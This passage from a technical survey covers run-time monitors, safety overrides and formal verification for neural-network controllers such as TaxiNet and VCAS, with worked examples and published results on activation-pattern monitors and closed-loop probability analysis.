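To create faulty networks, the researchers trained one only on morning images and ran it at 16:00, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* presents the work as a demonstration of how several technologies could fit together. The slides show individual runs without success rates or counts of unnecessary stops, so they show that the design can work but not how reliably.

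The monitors are also less independent than they look. The vision monitor and the network both use the camera, so low sun or a worn line can affect them together. The vision estimate also resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best GPS or vision estimate, so one bad reading can spread to all three monitors. The inertial monitor is a last resort because its position error grows quickly. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration produces a position error of half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

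More generally, Cofer questions whether engineers can always define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. Halting is a simple and usually safe backup for taxiing. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its backup has to be another manoeuvre that engineers must verify.

### How an override changes what the network learns

Developers train some controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives rewards. They often leave the override on during training to prevent crashes, so the network learns with the override in place and may not be safe without it.

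Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 networks to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups. They then tested the networks with the override on and off. These are the docking results for one training algorithm, PPO, with an implicit Simplex override during training:

| Task | Penalty for triggering the override | Docked, override on | Docked, override off |
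|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | no | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | no | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | yes | 89% | 92% |

The first row shows the clearest dependence on the override. That network had learned a strategy that usually succeeded only because the override corrected it. Only some seeds produced this dependence, so a developer cannot rule it out from one training run. The pendulum networks, an easier case, succeeded every time in the corresponding tests.

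Networks with similar success rates can also differ greatly in how often the override acts. With an explicit Simplex override in 2D docking, networks trained without a penalty docked in 85 per cent of tests, and those trained with one docked in 88 per cent. But the override acted on an average of 242 of 349 steps for the first group and on about one of 710 for the second. Hamilton and colleagues also trained networks with the override's command recorded as if the network had chosen it. These networks never docked, and the override acted at practically every step.

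Penalising the network for triggering the override worked best when training had to be safe. The most consistent method across all experiments was to train without the override and penalise the network for breaking the limits. This method is practical only where a violation does no damage, as in a simulator.

The networks in *Learning When to Act* (2026) output both a command and the wait before the next one, and longer waits reduce communication. Across three tasks, training with an override and its penalty made the average wait 1.27 to 1.84 times as long as training without them. In another variant, with a fixed waiting time, the override acted on 80.6 per cent of the pendulum's steps, and the system behaved like a conventional linear controller.

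Oh and colleagues prove that training with an override need not reduce final performance. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe command with a safe one and leaves every safe command unchanged. It also assumes that the vehicle starts in the safe set, that its behaviour does not change over time and that rewards are bounded. Under these assumptions, the executed policy is always safe and the filter leaves any safe policy unaltered, so the best result available with the filter is the best any safe policy can achieve. In simulated tasks, they recorded no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of networks trained without a filter.

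This is compatible with the dependence that Hamilton and colleagues found, because the theorem concerns the network and filter together. A network can output unsafe commands without penalty if the filter always corrects them, so the filter must stay on after training. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) makes the same point about shields, whose guarantee does not extend to the network alone. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the same filter in training and deployment, so that the network learns strategies that avoid needless overrides. But its filter relies on a second trained network to determine which commands are safe, and that network would need its own proof before the filter could give a formal guarantee.

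For activation-pattern analysis, the label must therefore refer to the network's own command. If an analyst labels the command after the override, every recording is acceptable and the tree has no unacceptable ones to separate out, as with TaxiNet's clamp. Recordings made with an override active also contain few states near or beyond the edge of the safe set, so rules learned from them have little support there.

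### Proving that the override is never needed

An engineer can also use the override's safety condition as a property to prove about the network. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed a method for this called VerSAILLE. It has three steps:

1. Describe the vehicle's motion and a control envelope, which is the set of commands permitted in each state. Prove in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe for an unlimited time. The proof uses an invariant, a condition on the state that remains true throughout.
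2. Derive from the envelope a formula that tests whether a given command is permitted in a given state. A technique called ModelPlex does this automatically, and the same formula can serve as a runtime check.
3. Ask a solver for a state that satisfies the invariant and in which the network's command fails the test. If there is none, the network with the modelled vehicle is safe forever.

For the robot, the invariant is p ≥ 0 and the test is p − v ≥ 0. The network v = ReLU(2p − 3) fails the test when p > 3, because its neuron is on and p − v equals 3 − p, which is negative. The network v = ReLU(p − 1) always passes, because p − v is 1 when its neuron is on and p when it is off, and neither is negative. An override using this test would never act on the second network, so the robot could run without it.

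*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, explains that the first step matters because tools that examine a network in isolation cannot establish that the closed loop stays safe over time. In VerSAILLE, the envelope proof covers the motion, and the network proof covers only one decision at a time. Teuber and colleagues show that the two proofs together guarantee safety for a trip of any length. They also don't need to find a backup, which Prebet and colleagues count as an advantage when there is no obvious backup.

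Real vehicles need more complicated tests than the robot. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and different conditions apply to different commands. Most network solvers accept only simple combinations of linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues wrote a second algorithm, Mosaic, which divides the inputs into regions and encloses each curved condition between straight pieces. A standard solver, nnenum, then handles the resulting linear queries.

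The enclosure can produce false counterexamples, which Mosaic removes using activation patterns. At each counterexample, it fixes the state of every neuron, which gives a region where the network is one linear formula. A second solver can then check the original curved condition exactly over that region, searching only over the network's few inputs instead of all its neurons. For a collision-avoidance system, Mosaic reduced the number of queries from a possible 39 trillion under simple rewriting to about 19,000.

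That system was VCAS, described in the previous section. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of its networks, each for a different previous advisory, with an intruder in level flight. They proved that only the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions per network. In one case, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advised a descent at that rate, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

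The two positive results don't cover the advisory "clear of conflict", so they don't show that the networks issue a warning whenever one is necessary. Even these two networks had counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending. The proofs also rely on nnenum, whose arithmetic is unreliable, as the previous section described. The largest network they have verified has 270 ReLUs.

Failed proofs are also useful. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. The network performed very well in simulation, but their method showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, where it was vulnerable to wind patterns that random tests rarely produced. Because Mosaic finds every unsafe region, engineers could retrain the network in those regions or switch to a backup only there.

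VerSAILLE still needs a correct vehicle model and a correct state. It suits VCAS because the network's inputs are the same physical quantities as in the envelope. TaxiNet has no formula for safe commands in terms of pixels, so an analyst would first need to prove a limit on the estimation error.

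## Checking activation patterns while the controller runs

Software on the aircraft can't compare TaxiNet's estimate with the true position unless another sensor supplies that position, but it can read the values of the network's neurons. For each image, it needs only a few comparisons to test whether the values in the dense layers satisfy a pattern.

The conclusion an engineer can draw from the test depends on where the pattern came from. If a solver has proved that the pattern implies an output range, every image that satisfies the pattern gives an output in that range. If a decision tree learned the pattern from recordings with large errors, an image that satisfies it is likely, but not certain, to give a large error. Researchers call the code that runs the test a monitor or a run-time guard in both cases, although only a proved pattern gives a guarantee.

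### A guarantee for one input at a time

Let L(x) be the values of the chosen layer for an input x, and let G be the rest of the network, so that F(x) = G(L(x)). Suppose a solver has proved that

σ(v) implies P(G(v)) for every vector v of values the layer can take.

This claim places no condition on the input x. The network already computes v = L(x) for each image, and ordinary code tests whether σ(v) holds. If it does, the output has property P, whether the camera is pointing at a familiar taxiway or a snowstorm.

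The steering network's rule "if h₁ and h₂ are both at most 2.5, the raw command lies within ±5" holds for any offset, because the command is 2(h₂ − h₁) and neither value can be negative. If a faulty sensor reports an offset of 50, h₁ is 49 and the rule's condition is not met. If the sensor reports 3 when the vehicle is really at −3, the condition is met and the command of −4 is in range, but it steers the vehicle the wrong way.

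If the test fails, the output may still be good, but the code has no guarantee for that input and has to fall back on something else, such as a backup controller or a new picture.

The code must check every assumption the solver used in the proof. In the first round of Prophecy's proving loop, the solver assumes that the input and the layer's values lie in recorded boxes, so the code would have to check both boxes for every image. If a proof covers all values of the layer, the code only has to test the pattern. Such a proof also avoids some of the deployment problems described earlier. If a change in resizing or a rounding error in a convolution alters the layer's values, the code tests the altered values, and the guarantee applies to them. Only the pattern test and the layers after it have to match the solver's model.

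Such a proof can also be much smaller. With a pattern in TaxiNet's 100-neuron layer, the solver would have to model only the output layer and the two dense layers before it, which have 60 neurons in total. But as with the single-layer proofs described earlier, the proof of a true rule can fail because of layer values that no image produces.

If the property is just an output range, it is simpler for code to test the output directly, which takes no proof and never rejects an output that is in range. A pattern test is useful when the output alone can't show whether the property holds. For example, an engineer may want to know that changing h₁ and h₂ by up to 0.1 each would not push the command past 5. The command alone doesn't show this, but the pattern "h₁ and h₂ are both at most 2.4" does. The output alone is also not enough to check requirements that depend on what the camera sees.

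### Proving a requirement about the scene

For the DATE design conference in 2020, Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, examined a network from Audi that takes a camera image and returns the next point and direction for a car to follow. One requirement was that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. Nobody can write "the road bends right" as a formula over pixels, and the full network was too large for a solver. Their method avoids both problems by working near the output:

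1. Choose a layer close to the output and attach a small second network to it. Train this network, the characterizer, on labelled images to recognise from the layer's values whether the road bends right.
2. Record the smallest and largest value of each neuron in the layer over the training images.
3. Ask a solver for layer values within these bounds for which the characterizer answers "yes" and the main network steers far left.
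4. While the car is driving, check that each image's layer values stay within the bounds, and issue a warning if they don't.

If the solver finds no such values, the requirement holds for every image that stays within the bounds and gets a "yes" from the characterizer. The engineer gets a warning when the proof's assumption has failed.

Cheng and colleagues found that bounds that hold for every possible picture, which would make step 4 unnecessary, always led to counterexamples far from anything a car would see, such as pictures without texture. Experts rejected these counterexamples. Even the recorded bounds were often too loose, so in some cases the team also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. For example, if two neurons always have equal values in the recordings, requiring their difference to be zero removes every unequal combination from the box.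 The difference is just as easy to check on the road as the original bounds.

Using training data from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved some properties, including the one about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never outputs a straight course when the road bends right, and they suspected that the network itself was the cause.

The bounds check does not detect the characterizer's mistakes. If 2 per cent of all images show a right-hand bend that the characterizer misses, the proof does not apply to those images, and the code gives no warning as long as their layer values are in bounds. The researchers therefore call the result a statistical guarantee. In this example it would be 98 per cent, provided the network's output was safe for every training image the characterizer missed. For some properties, such as traffic in the next lane, the characterizer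 did little better than chance. The researchers attribute this to the network's earlier layers discarding information that is irrelevant to the output.

### Predicting TaxiNet's errors

In their 2023 closed-loop study, Păsăreanu and colleagues used learned patterns to reject images that TaxiNet was likely to get wrong. They ran Prophecy on 5,554 images to extract rules that predict errors above 1 metre in distance or 5 degrees in heading. The rules set numeric thresholds on neurons in the three dense layers. One has eight conditions on seven neurons and a support of 755. They applied the rules with high support to a separate set of 11,108 images and rejected any image that satisfied at least one rule. In their model of the system, the aircraft takes another picture after a rejection and aborts after too many rejections in a row, so rejections affect its risk of leaving the taxiway.

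The guard rejected 1,983 images and passed 9,125, or 82.1 per cent:

| | All images | Images that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct heading class | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Correct position class | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Mean heading error | 7.86° | 6.39° |
| Mean distance error | 1.185 m | 1.07 m |

The estimates improved, but the mean errors are still above the tolerances.

The classes exist because the study's controller works with coarse categories instead of exact numbers: three for heading and five for position. The heading tables also show what the guard rejected. TaxiNet chose the correct heading class for 7,775 of all the images and for 6,935 of those that passed. The difference, 840, is the number of rejected images with the correct class, or 42 per cent of the rejections. The tables give a breakdown by true heading:

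| True heading | Images rejected | Of these, correct class | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 110 | 108 | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| straight | 1,497 | 723 | 67.5% | 72.7% |
| right | 376 | 9 | 51.6% | 63.2% |

The guard's rejections were most accurate where TaxiNet was least accurate. Nearly all the images it rejected had the wrong class when the aircraft was heading right, but nearly all had the correct class when it was heading left. Of the 1,983 images it rejected, 840 had the correct heading class. Random rejection would have discarded about 1,388 such images, so the patterns carry some information about errors. The guard still passed 2,190 of the 3,333 images with the wrong heading class. The published position counts do not add up to the 9,125 images that passed, so the same calculation isn't possible for position.

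The 840 images are not all false alarms, because the rules predict whether an error exceeds a tolerance, not whether the class is correct. Suppose the "straight" class runs from −10 to 10 degrees. If the true heading is 8 degrees and TaxiNet returns −8, the class is correct but the error is 16 degrees, so the guard should reject the image. A true heading of 9 degrees and an output of 11 give the wrong class, but the error is well within tolerance. The guard may also be right to reject an image for its distance error alone. The tables don't show how many of the rejected images were within both tolerances.

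### Voting among rules

The TaxiNet guard uses only rules for errors. Prophecy's monitor, in the 2025 version by Gopinath and colleagues, also uses rules for correct outputs and combines several layers. At each layer, the rule that the input satisfies counts as one vote for "correct" or "incorrect". The monitor outputs the majority vote, or "uncertain" if there is a tie. The votes are not fully independent, because each layer computes its values from the layer before.

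The older implementation searched through a list of rules for every input. The new one can store the decision tree and follow a single path from the root to a leaf. In tests on digits, small photographs and diabetes records, this reduced the running time by an average of 69.6 per cent. The two modes can give different answers because the list contains only rules from pure leaves, while the tree also returns a label for an input that ends in an impure leaf.

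### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors record how the network processes its training data and warn when a new input looks different, so they don't need examples of errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from predicting errors, and treats a breach of the stated operating conditions, such as permitted weather, as a third category. The paper applies monitoring to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It notes that unfamiliarity is only a rough indicator of error, since a network may handle a new kind of image well and fail on a familiar one.

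In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) run the network on the training images it classifies correctly and store, for each category, the on/off patterns of the monitored neurons in a late ReLU layer. In operation, the monitor compares each new pattern with those stored for the predicted category and warns if all of them differ from it in more than γ neurons. With γ = 1, for example, if 001 is stored, the monitor also accepts 101, 011 and 000.

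They tested the method on handwritten digits and on German traffic signs, where they monitored only the stop sign and a quarter of the 84 neurons in the layer:

| Data | γ | Images with a warning | Warnings where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
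| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

Raising γ makes each warning more informative, but the monitor misses more errors. On a set of 10,000 digits, the percentages correspond to warnings for 82, 44 and 19 of the 119 misclassified images, so the most informative digit monitor misses 84 per cent of the errors. The stop-sign percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images. If the set is that size, the final 54.54 per cent is 6 images out of 11.

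A warning from this monitor always means that no correctly classified training image of the predicted category produced a pattern within distance γ of the current one. When the monitor gives no warning, a similar pattern did occur in training, but that doesn't guarantee that the output is correct or even in range.

### Boxes around layer values

On/off patterns discard the size of each neuron's value, and storing them takes a lot of memory. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) groups a layer's training values for each category into clusters and draws a box around each cluster, spanning each neuron's smallest to largest value in that cluster. The monitor accepts a prediction if the layer's values fall inside one of the boxes for the predicted category. This works with any activation function, including TaxiNet's ELU. But a network that estimates a quantity has no categories,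 so an engineer would first have to define some, such as ranges of estimated distance.

In the steering network, offsets of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 all give the pattern "h₁ on, h₂ off", with h₁ between 0.5 and 2. An offset of 4 gives the same pattern, so a stored-pattern monitor accepts it even though the command is out of tolerance. A box monitor rejects it because h₁ is 3, outside that range. The box monitor also rejects an offset of 1.2, where h₁ is 0.2 and the command is within tolerance. Enlarging the box would reduce these false alarms but make the monitor miss more errors.

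Henzinger and colleagues timed both approaches on images of handwritten digits. Checking 10,000 images took 2 seconds with boxes in four layers and 17 seconds with stored patterns in one layer. Building the box monitor took 8 seconds and building the pattern monitor took 48, but the 8 seconds appear to leave out the clustering, which took another 159. On the 84-neuron layer of another network, the stored patterns exceeded 8 gigabytes of memory when the researchers monitored every neuron.

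They tested detection by training networks on some of a dataset's categories and then presenting images from the others as unfamiliar. Watching more layers caught more of the unfamiliar images but also raised more warnings overall. They point out that a value outside the boxes certainly did not occur in the training data, but a value inside them may still come from a kind of input that was absent from that data.

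The original method gives only a yes or no, so it rejects an image with one value slightly outside a box the same way it rejects an image with 90 values outside. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a monitor that counts the neurons outside their bounds and warns only above a threshold. The paper does not settle which layer to watch or what to do about familiar inputs that the network gets wrong.

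Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, also count the values outside each box and take the lowest count over all boxes for the predicted category. They combine the two kinds of monitor by grouping training inputs by on/off pattern before drawing boxes around the numeric values. For convolutional layers, they replace the individual neurons with three numbers per channel: the share of positions that are on, the minimum and the maximum. This keeps the monitor from reacting whenever an object moves within the picture. In their tests on image classifiers, the method robustly separated familiar from unfamiliar images, but they did not test it on control or position estimates.

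### Guaranteeing silence near the training data

Small changes in lighting can push a neuron just past its recorded limit and cause a false alarm. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) prevents this by computing bounds on every monitored neuron for each training image. These bounds hold for all changes up to Δ in the input or at an earlier layer, and the monitor uses them instead of the single recorded value. If a training offset in the steering network is 2 and Δ is 0.1, the bounds for h₁ are 0.9 and 1.1. If the offset is 1.05, h₁ could be on or off, so an on/off monitor accepts both states.

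The result is a proof that the monitor gives no warning for any input within Δ of a training input. This guarantee covers only the warnings, so it holds even if the network's outputs are wrong for all those inputs.

Cheng tried the method on a laboratory race track, with a network that turned images into points for a vehicle to follow. False alarms fell from 0.62 to 0.125 per cent of images, while the monitor detected darkness, construction sites and ice about as often as before. If a camera took ten pictures a second and false alarms were evenly spread, the monitor would raise one every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Some other monitors had no false alarms, but they rarely gave any warnings.

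### Comparing monitors on the same networks

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compared Prophecy with two other tools for predicting a network's errors, SelfChecker and DeepInfer. Two of Prophecy's developers took part in the study. SelfChecker estimates, at several layers, which category's training data the input most resembles, and warns if most layers disagree with the network's answer. DeepInfer works backwards from a condition on the output to conditions on the input, and counts how many of these input conditions a new input violates. The tests used 29 small networks for tabular data, such as bank and medical records, and one classifier of small colour photographs.

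They scored each tool with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the warnings match the errors perfectly and 0 if they are no better than chance:

| Tool | Average on tabular data | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| SelfChecker | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Prophecy | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | not reported | 0.50 |

The ranking is unreliable because the published counts are inconsistent about how many errors there were to find. The photograph classifier gets 1,955 of its 10,000 test images wrong, but the counts behind DeepInfer's score include 4,401 errors. The first bank network makes 202 errors, but the counts include 648 for DeepInfer, 538 for SelfChecker and 232 for Prophecy. Pinconschi and colleagues warn that the tools' developers define the measures differently. They only partly reproduced DeepInfer's original results, and they had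 to modify DeepInfer and SelfChecker to run each on the kind of data it wasn't designed for.

In the first run on photographs, Prophecy caught only 91 of 1,860 errors because the classifier was so accurate on its training data that the decision trees had few errors to learn from. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples, Prophecy caught 1,511 of 2,043 errors, but it also issued 1,423 false warnings, nearly half its total. In a replication of its original test, SelfChecker caught 1,251 of 1,955 errors with only 239 false warnings.

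SelfChecker is accurate but slow. It took 23 minutes to check the test images, or about 135 milliseconds each, while Prophecy took 26 seconds, or less than 3 milliseconds each. On that machine, SelfChecker would be too slow for a controller that handles ten images a second.

Each false warning also takes the network out of use for a moment, so *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates monitors by both the safety they add and the availability they take away. The balanced version of Prophecy would interrupt the photograph classifier on 29 per cent of images, about half of them needlessly, and would still miss a quarter of the errors.

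## From the network to the vehicle: guarantees for the closed loop

Monitors and solver proofs mostly apply to one output at a time, but a vehicle's safety depends on a sequence of outputs, because each command moves the vehicle and so changes the network's next input.

The steering network from earlier sections shows how much these two things can differ. Suppose its command u is a sideways speed that the vehicle holds for T seconds, so an offset e becomes e + Tu. Suppose also that the vehicle is safe at offsets from −4 to 4.

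If the network issues a command every second, the next offset is e + u, which is the error from the earlier tables and is never larger than 2. The vehicle therefore stays within its limits, even though the command at e = 4 is out of tolerance. If the network issues a command only every two seconds, the vehicle can leave its limits. At an offset of 3, the command is −4, which is within tolerance, but over two seconds it moves the vehicle 8 units, to −5.

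The network and every rule about it are the same in both cases. To say anything about the vehicle, an analyst also needs a model of how it moves.

### Replacing the camera and network with error rates

Nobody has proved a limit on TaxiNet's estimation error, but its error rates are easy to measure. In their closed-loop study, Păsăreanu and colleagues took the camera and the network out of the model and put a table of probabilities in their place. The probabilities come from a confusion matrix, which counts how often TaxiNet assigned images of each true class to each estimated class. For heading, the 11,108 images give:

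| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The rest of the model is small too. The taxiway has five strips, and the controller uses the estimated classes to steer left, right or straight. If a move leaves the aircraft at an angle, the aircraft also drifts one strip in that direction. Two error states represent violations of the 8-metre and 35-degree limits.

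The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, computes the probability of reaching an error state within a given number of steps. The computation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. It should go straight on its first move, but it does so with probability 0.61, turning right with probability 0.27 and left with probability 0.12. Nearly all the right turns happen because TaxiNet misclassifies the straight heading as a left one and the controller corrects for that supposed left heading.

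Păsăreanu and colleagues plot their results as curves, but they also list the transition probabilities, from which these figures follow:

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway within three moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns too far within three moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Average number of moves until one of these happens | 46 | 87 |

The guard from the previous section, which rejects images that match a pattern for large errors, roughly halves the risk. But every state in the chain has some path to an error state, so the modelled aircraft eventually fails with or without the guard, and 87 moves is a fairly short taxi ride.

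The absolute figures are a poor guide to how a real aircraft would behave, because the model is so coarse. One wrong turn shifts the aircraft by a whole strip, and there are only five strips in 16 metres. The comparison between the two columns is more useful, although it slightly overstates the guard's benefit because the modelled aircraft stands still while it takes another picture, whereas a real one would keep rolling.

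### What the probabilities assume

The modelled aircraft aborts after ten rejected images in a row. The guard rejects 17.9 per cent of images, so if rejections are independent, the probability of an abort is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, for each estimate the controller needs.

That figure is too low even on the study's own data. The guard rejected 21.3 per cent of the images with a straight heading, and 0.213¹⁰ is more than five times that figure. Păsăreanu and colleagues used one rejection rate for all states, though they note that a separate rate for each state would be more precise.

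The independence assumption is the bigger problem. The aircraft takes the repeated pictures from the same place in the same light, so whatever caused the first rejection is probably still present. Suppose a low sun occurs 1 per cent of the time and makes the guard reject 90 per cent of images. The overall rejection rate could still be 17.9 per cent, but the probability of ten rejections in a row would be at least 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1 in 290, which is some 100,000 times the original figure.

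The same applies to TaxiNet's errors. The chain samples a new estimate at every step, so a wrong heading estimate is often followed by a correct one. But if a skid mark makes the network misread the heading for several frames in a row, the real aircraft keeps turning the wrong way.

Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of images stays fixed and that the dataset consists of independent draws from it. A new airport or a different season could change the distribution. Independence is doubtful if the images are neighbouring frames from a moving aircraft, like those in the 2021 study.

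Even if both hold, the table contains estimates from a finite sample. To allow for this, Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT, which turns the image counts into a confidence interval for the probability of failure. At confidence levels from 95 to 99 per cent, the intervals were narrower with the guard. But they could do this only for a horizon of four steps, which allows three moves in their code, because longer horizons exceeded their two-hour limit.

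They also had to leave out every transition that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 398 images from the far left strip gave an estimate on the right. By the 3/n rule from earlier, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75 per cent. They could compute the interval both with and without these transitions in only one case, over three steps, and leaving them out made little difference there.

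Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that formal proofs could show such transitions to be impossible. Here, a proof about the network would directly improve a claim about the vehicle. The familiar obstacle is that the solver would need a description of all images taken from the far left.

### Working backwards from the vehicle

A worst-case analysis does not use error rates. In the assumption-generation study, Păsăreanu and colleagues allow the network to return any estimate at any time, then work out which sequences of estimates would be dangerous. From this they derive the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on the estimates that still keeps the vehicle safe.

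They first check that the system is safe with perfect estimates, since otherwise the fault lies in the controller or the vehicle. They then build the assumption in five steps:

1. Combine the controller and the vehicle model into one state machine with an error state for every violation. Hide all events that the assumption may not refer to.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If a state leads to the error through a hidden event or a movement of the vehicle, mark it as an error too, because no estimate can prevent what happens next.
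3. Merge states that the visible events cannot tell apart. If any state in a merged group is an error, the whole group counts as one.
4. Add a harmless extra state for event sequences that the system never produces, so that the assumption does not restrict them.
5. Delete the error state and every transition into it.

They prove that, when the resulting assumption refers to both true states and estimates, a perception system (the network together with the camera) satisfies it if and only if the complete system is safe.

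The smallest example is the three-strip taxiway from the section on overrides. Each of its three commands follows from three of the nine possible estimates. Starting in the middle and parallel to the line, the aircraft can reach seven true states:

| True state | Safe commands | Safe estimates |
|---|---|---|
| middle, parallel | any | 9 of 9 |
| middle, heading left | straight, right | 6 of 9 |
| middle, heading right | straight, left | 6 of 9 |
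| left strip, parallel | straight, right | 6 of 9 |
| right strip, parallel | straight, left | 6 of 9 |
| left strip, heading left | right | 3 of 9 |
| right strip, heading right | left | 3 of 9 |

Păsăreanu and colleagues turn such rows into local specifications, which are requirements on single images. The last row covers an aircraft between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the line with a heading between 11.66 and 35 degrees to the right. TaxiNet may then output the middle strip, as long as it also outputs a right heading, because the controller will still turn left.

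If the aircraft is 7 metres off the centreline and the network returns 0, the estimate can be safe even though the error is seven times Boeing's tolerance of 1 metre. A heading error of 2 degrees is within Boeing's 5-degree tolerance but can be unsafe here if it moves the estimate across the boundary at 11.66 degrees. Boeing's tolerances are the same at every position, while the local specifications depend on what the controller does next. An analyst could use the local specifications as labels when extracting activation patterns, and the resulting rules would then relate more directly to safety. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses the specifications to help draw up requirements for the network.

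Finer strips make the model much larger but the assumption only slightly so:

| Strips | States in the assumption | States in controller and vehicle model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 43 | 2,151 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 151 | 23,859 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 301 | 92,709 | 81.5 s |

These assumptions refer only to estimates. Their sizes all fit one formula, 3n − 2 states for n strips, with one state for each true state the aircraft can reach. The aircraft can be parallel to the line in any strip, but it can't be heading left in the rightmost strip or right in the leftmost, because a move that ends with the aircraft heading left or right also takes it one strip in that direction.

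### A monitor that sees only estimates

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, so they use the assumption as the monitor described in the section on overrides. A monitor that also received the true state from another sensor could look up the corresponding row in the table, but one that receives only estimates relies on dead reckoning.

Dead reckoning loses nothing as long as its assumptions about the start and the motion hold, but uncertainty does cause a loss. Suppose the aircraft starts parallel to the line but may be in any of the three strips. A left turn would be fatal in the left strip and a right turn in the right one, so the monitor can permit only estimates that lead to "straight", which keeps the aircraft safe but prevents it from ever steering.

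Now suppose the aircraft's heading is also unknown. An aircraft in the left strip heading left must turn right, while one in the right strip heading right must turn left. No estimate is safe for both, so the assumption is empty. This happens because step 3 treats a whole merged group as dangerous if any state in it is dangerous. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that, in general, the fewer events an assumption may refer to, the fewer sequences it permits, possibly none.

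Even with a known start, a monitor can be too strict to use. With the error rates the study lists for its three-strip model, the monitor aborts at about the 15th estimate on average. Each abort is correct, because the command would have taken the modelled aircraft off the taxiway or turned it too far, but a taxiing system that stops this often needs a better network.

### Checking every activation region for one step

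If a network's inputs are the vehicle's own state, as in ACAS Xu, an analyst can put the network and the vehicle's equations into one query. The aim is to find an invariant set, a set of states that the vehicle never leaves once inside. As in the safety argument for overrides, showing that a single step from every state in the set ends inside the set proves that the vehicle stays there for a trip of any length.

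Within an activation region a ReLU network is linear, so if the vehicle model is linear too, the next state is a linear function of the current one. For the steering network and the limits ±4:

| Region | Next offset, T = 1 | Range | Next offset, T = 2 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both neurons off | e | −1 to 1 | e | −1 to 1 |
| h₁ on, h₂ off | 2 − e | −2 to 1 | 4 − 3e | −8 to 1 |
| h₁ off, h₂ on | −2 − e | −1 to 2 | −4 − 3e | −1 to 8 |

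With one-second commands, every range lies within ±4, which proves that the vehicle stays within those bounds forever. The proof fails with two-second commands because the vehicle can actually leave those bounds, moving from an offset of 4 to −8.

A smaller set can still be invariant. With T = 2, a vehicle that starts within 2 of its line never goes beyond 2, although from exactly 2 it swings between 2 and −2 forever. A failed check therefore shows that the chosen set is not invariant, but the vehicle may still be safe from its actual starting point.

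The same check can include an estimation error, to find how large an error the vehicle can tolerate. Let the network receive e + d instead of e, where d is an error of at most δ in either direction. With T = 1 and h₁ on, the next offset is 2 − e − 2d. The worst case is e = 4 and d = δ, which gives −2 − 2δ, so the vehicle stays within ±4 as long as δ is at most 1. The other regions give no tighter limit. This vehicle would therefore be safe with a camera network whose estimate is proven to be always within 1 of the true offset. If the proof covers only images that match a pattern, the other images need a fallback with its own proof.

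Ferlez and Shoukry describe the general procedure in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*. For a vehicle whose next state is Ax + B·F(x), where F is the network, they solve one linear program for each region and each flat side of the set being tested for invariance. They tested the procedure on randomly generated lattice networks with two inputs, each paired with a random vehicle model. None of the sets was invariant, so it could stop at the first counterexample, and the published times don't show how long a complete proof takes.

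### Barrier functions made of ReLUs

Random sets fail because invariant sets have to allow for speed as well as position, which usually gives them awkward shapes. One solution is to train a second network to describe the set with a barrier function b(x), which should be zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. The activation patterns here are those of the barrier network, not the controller.

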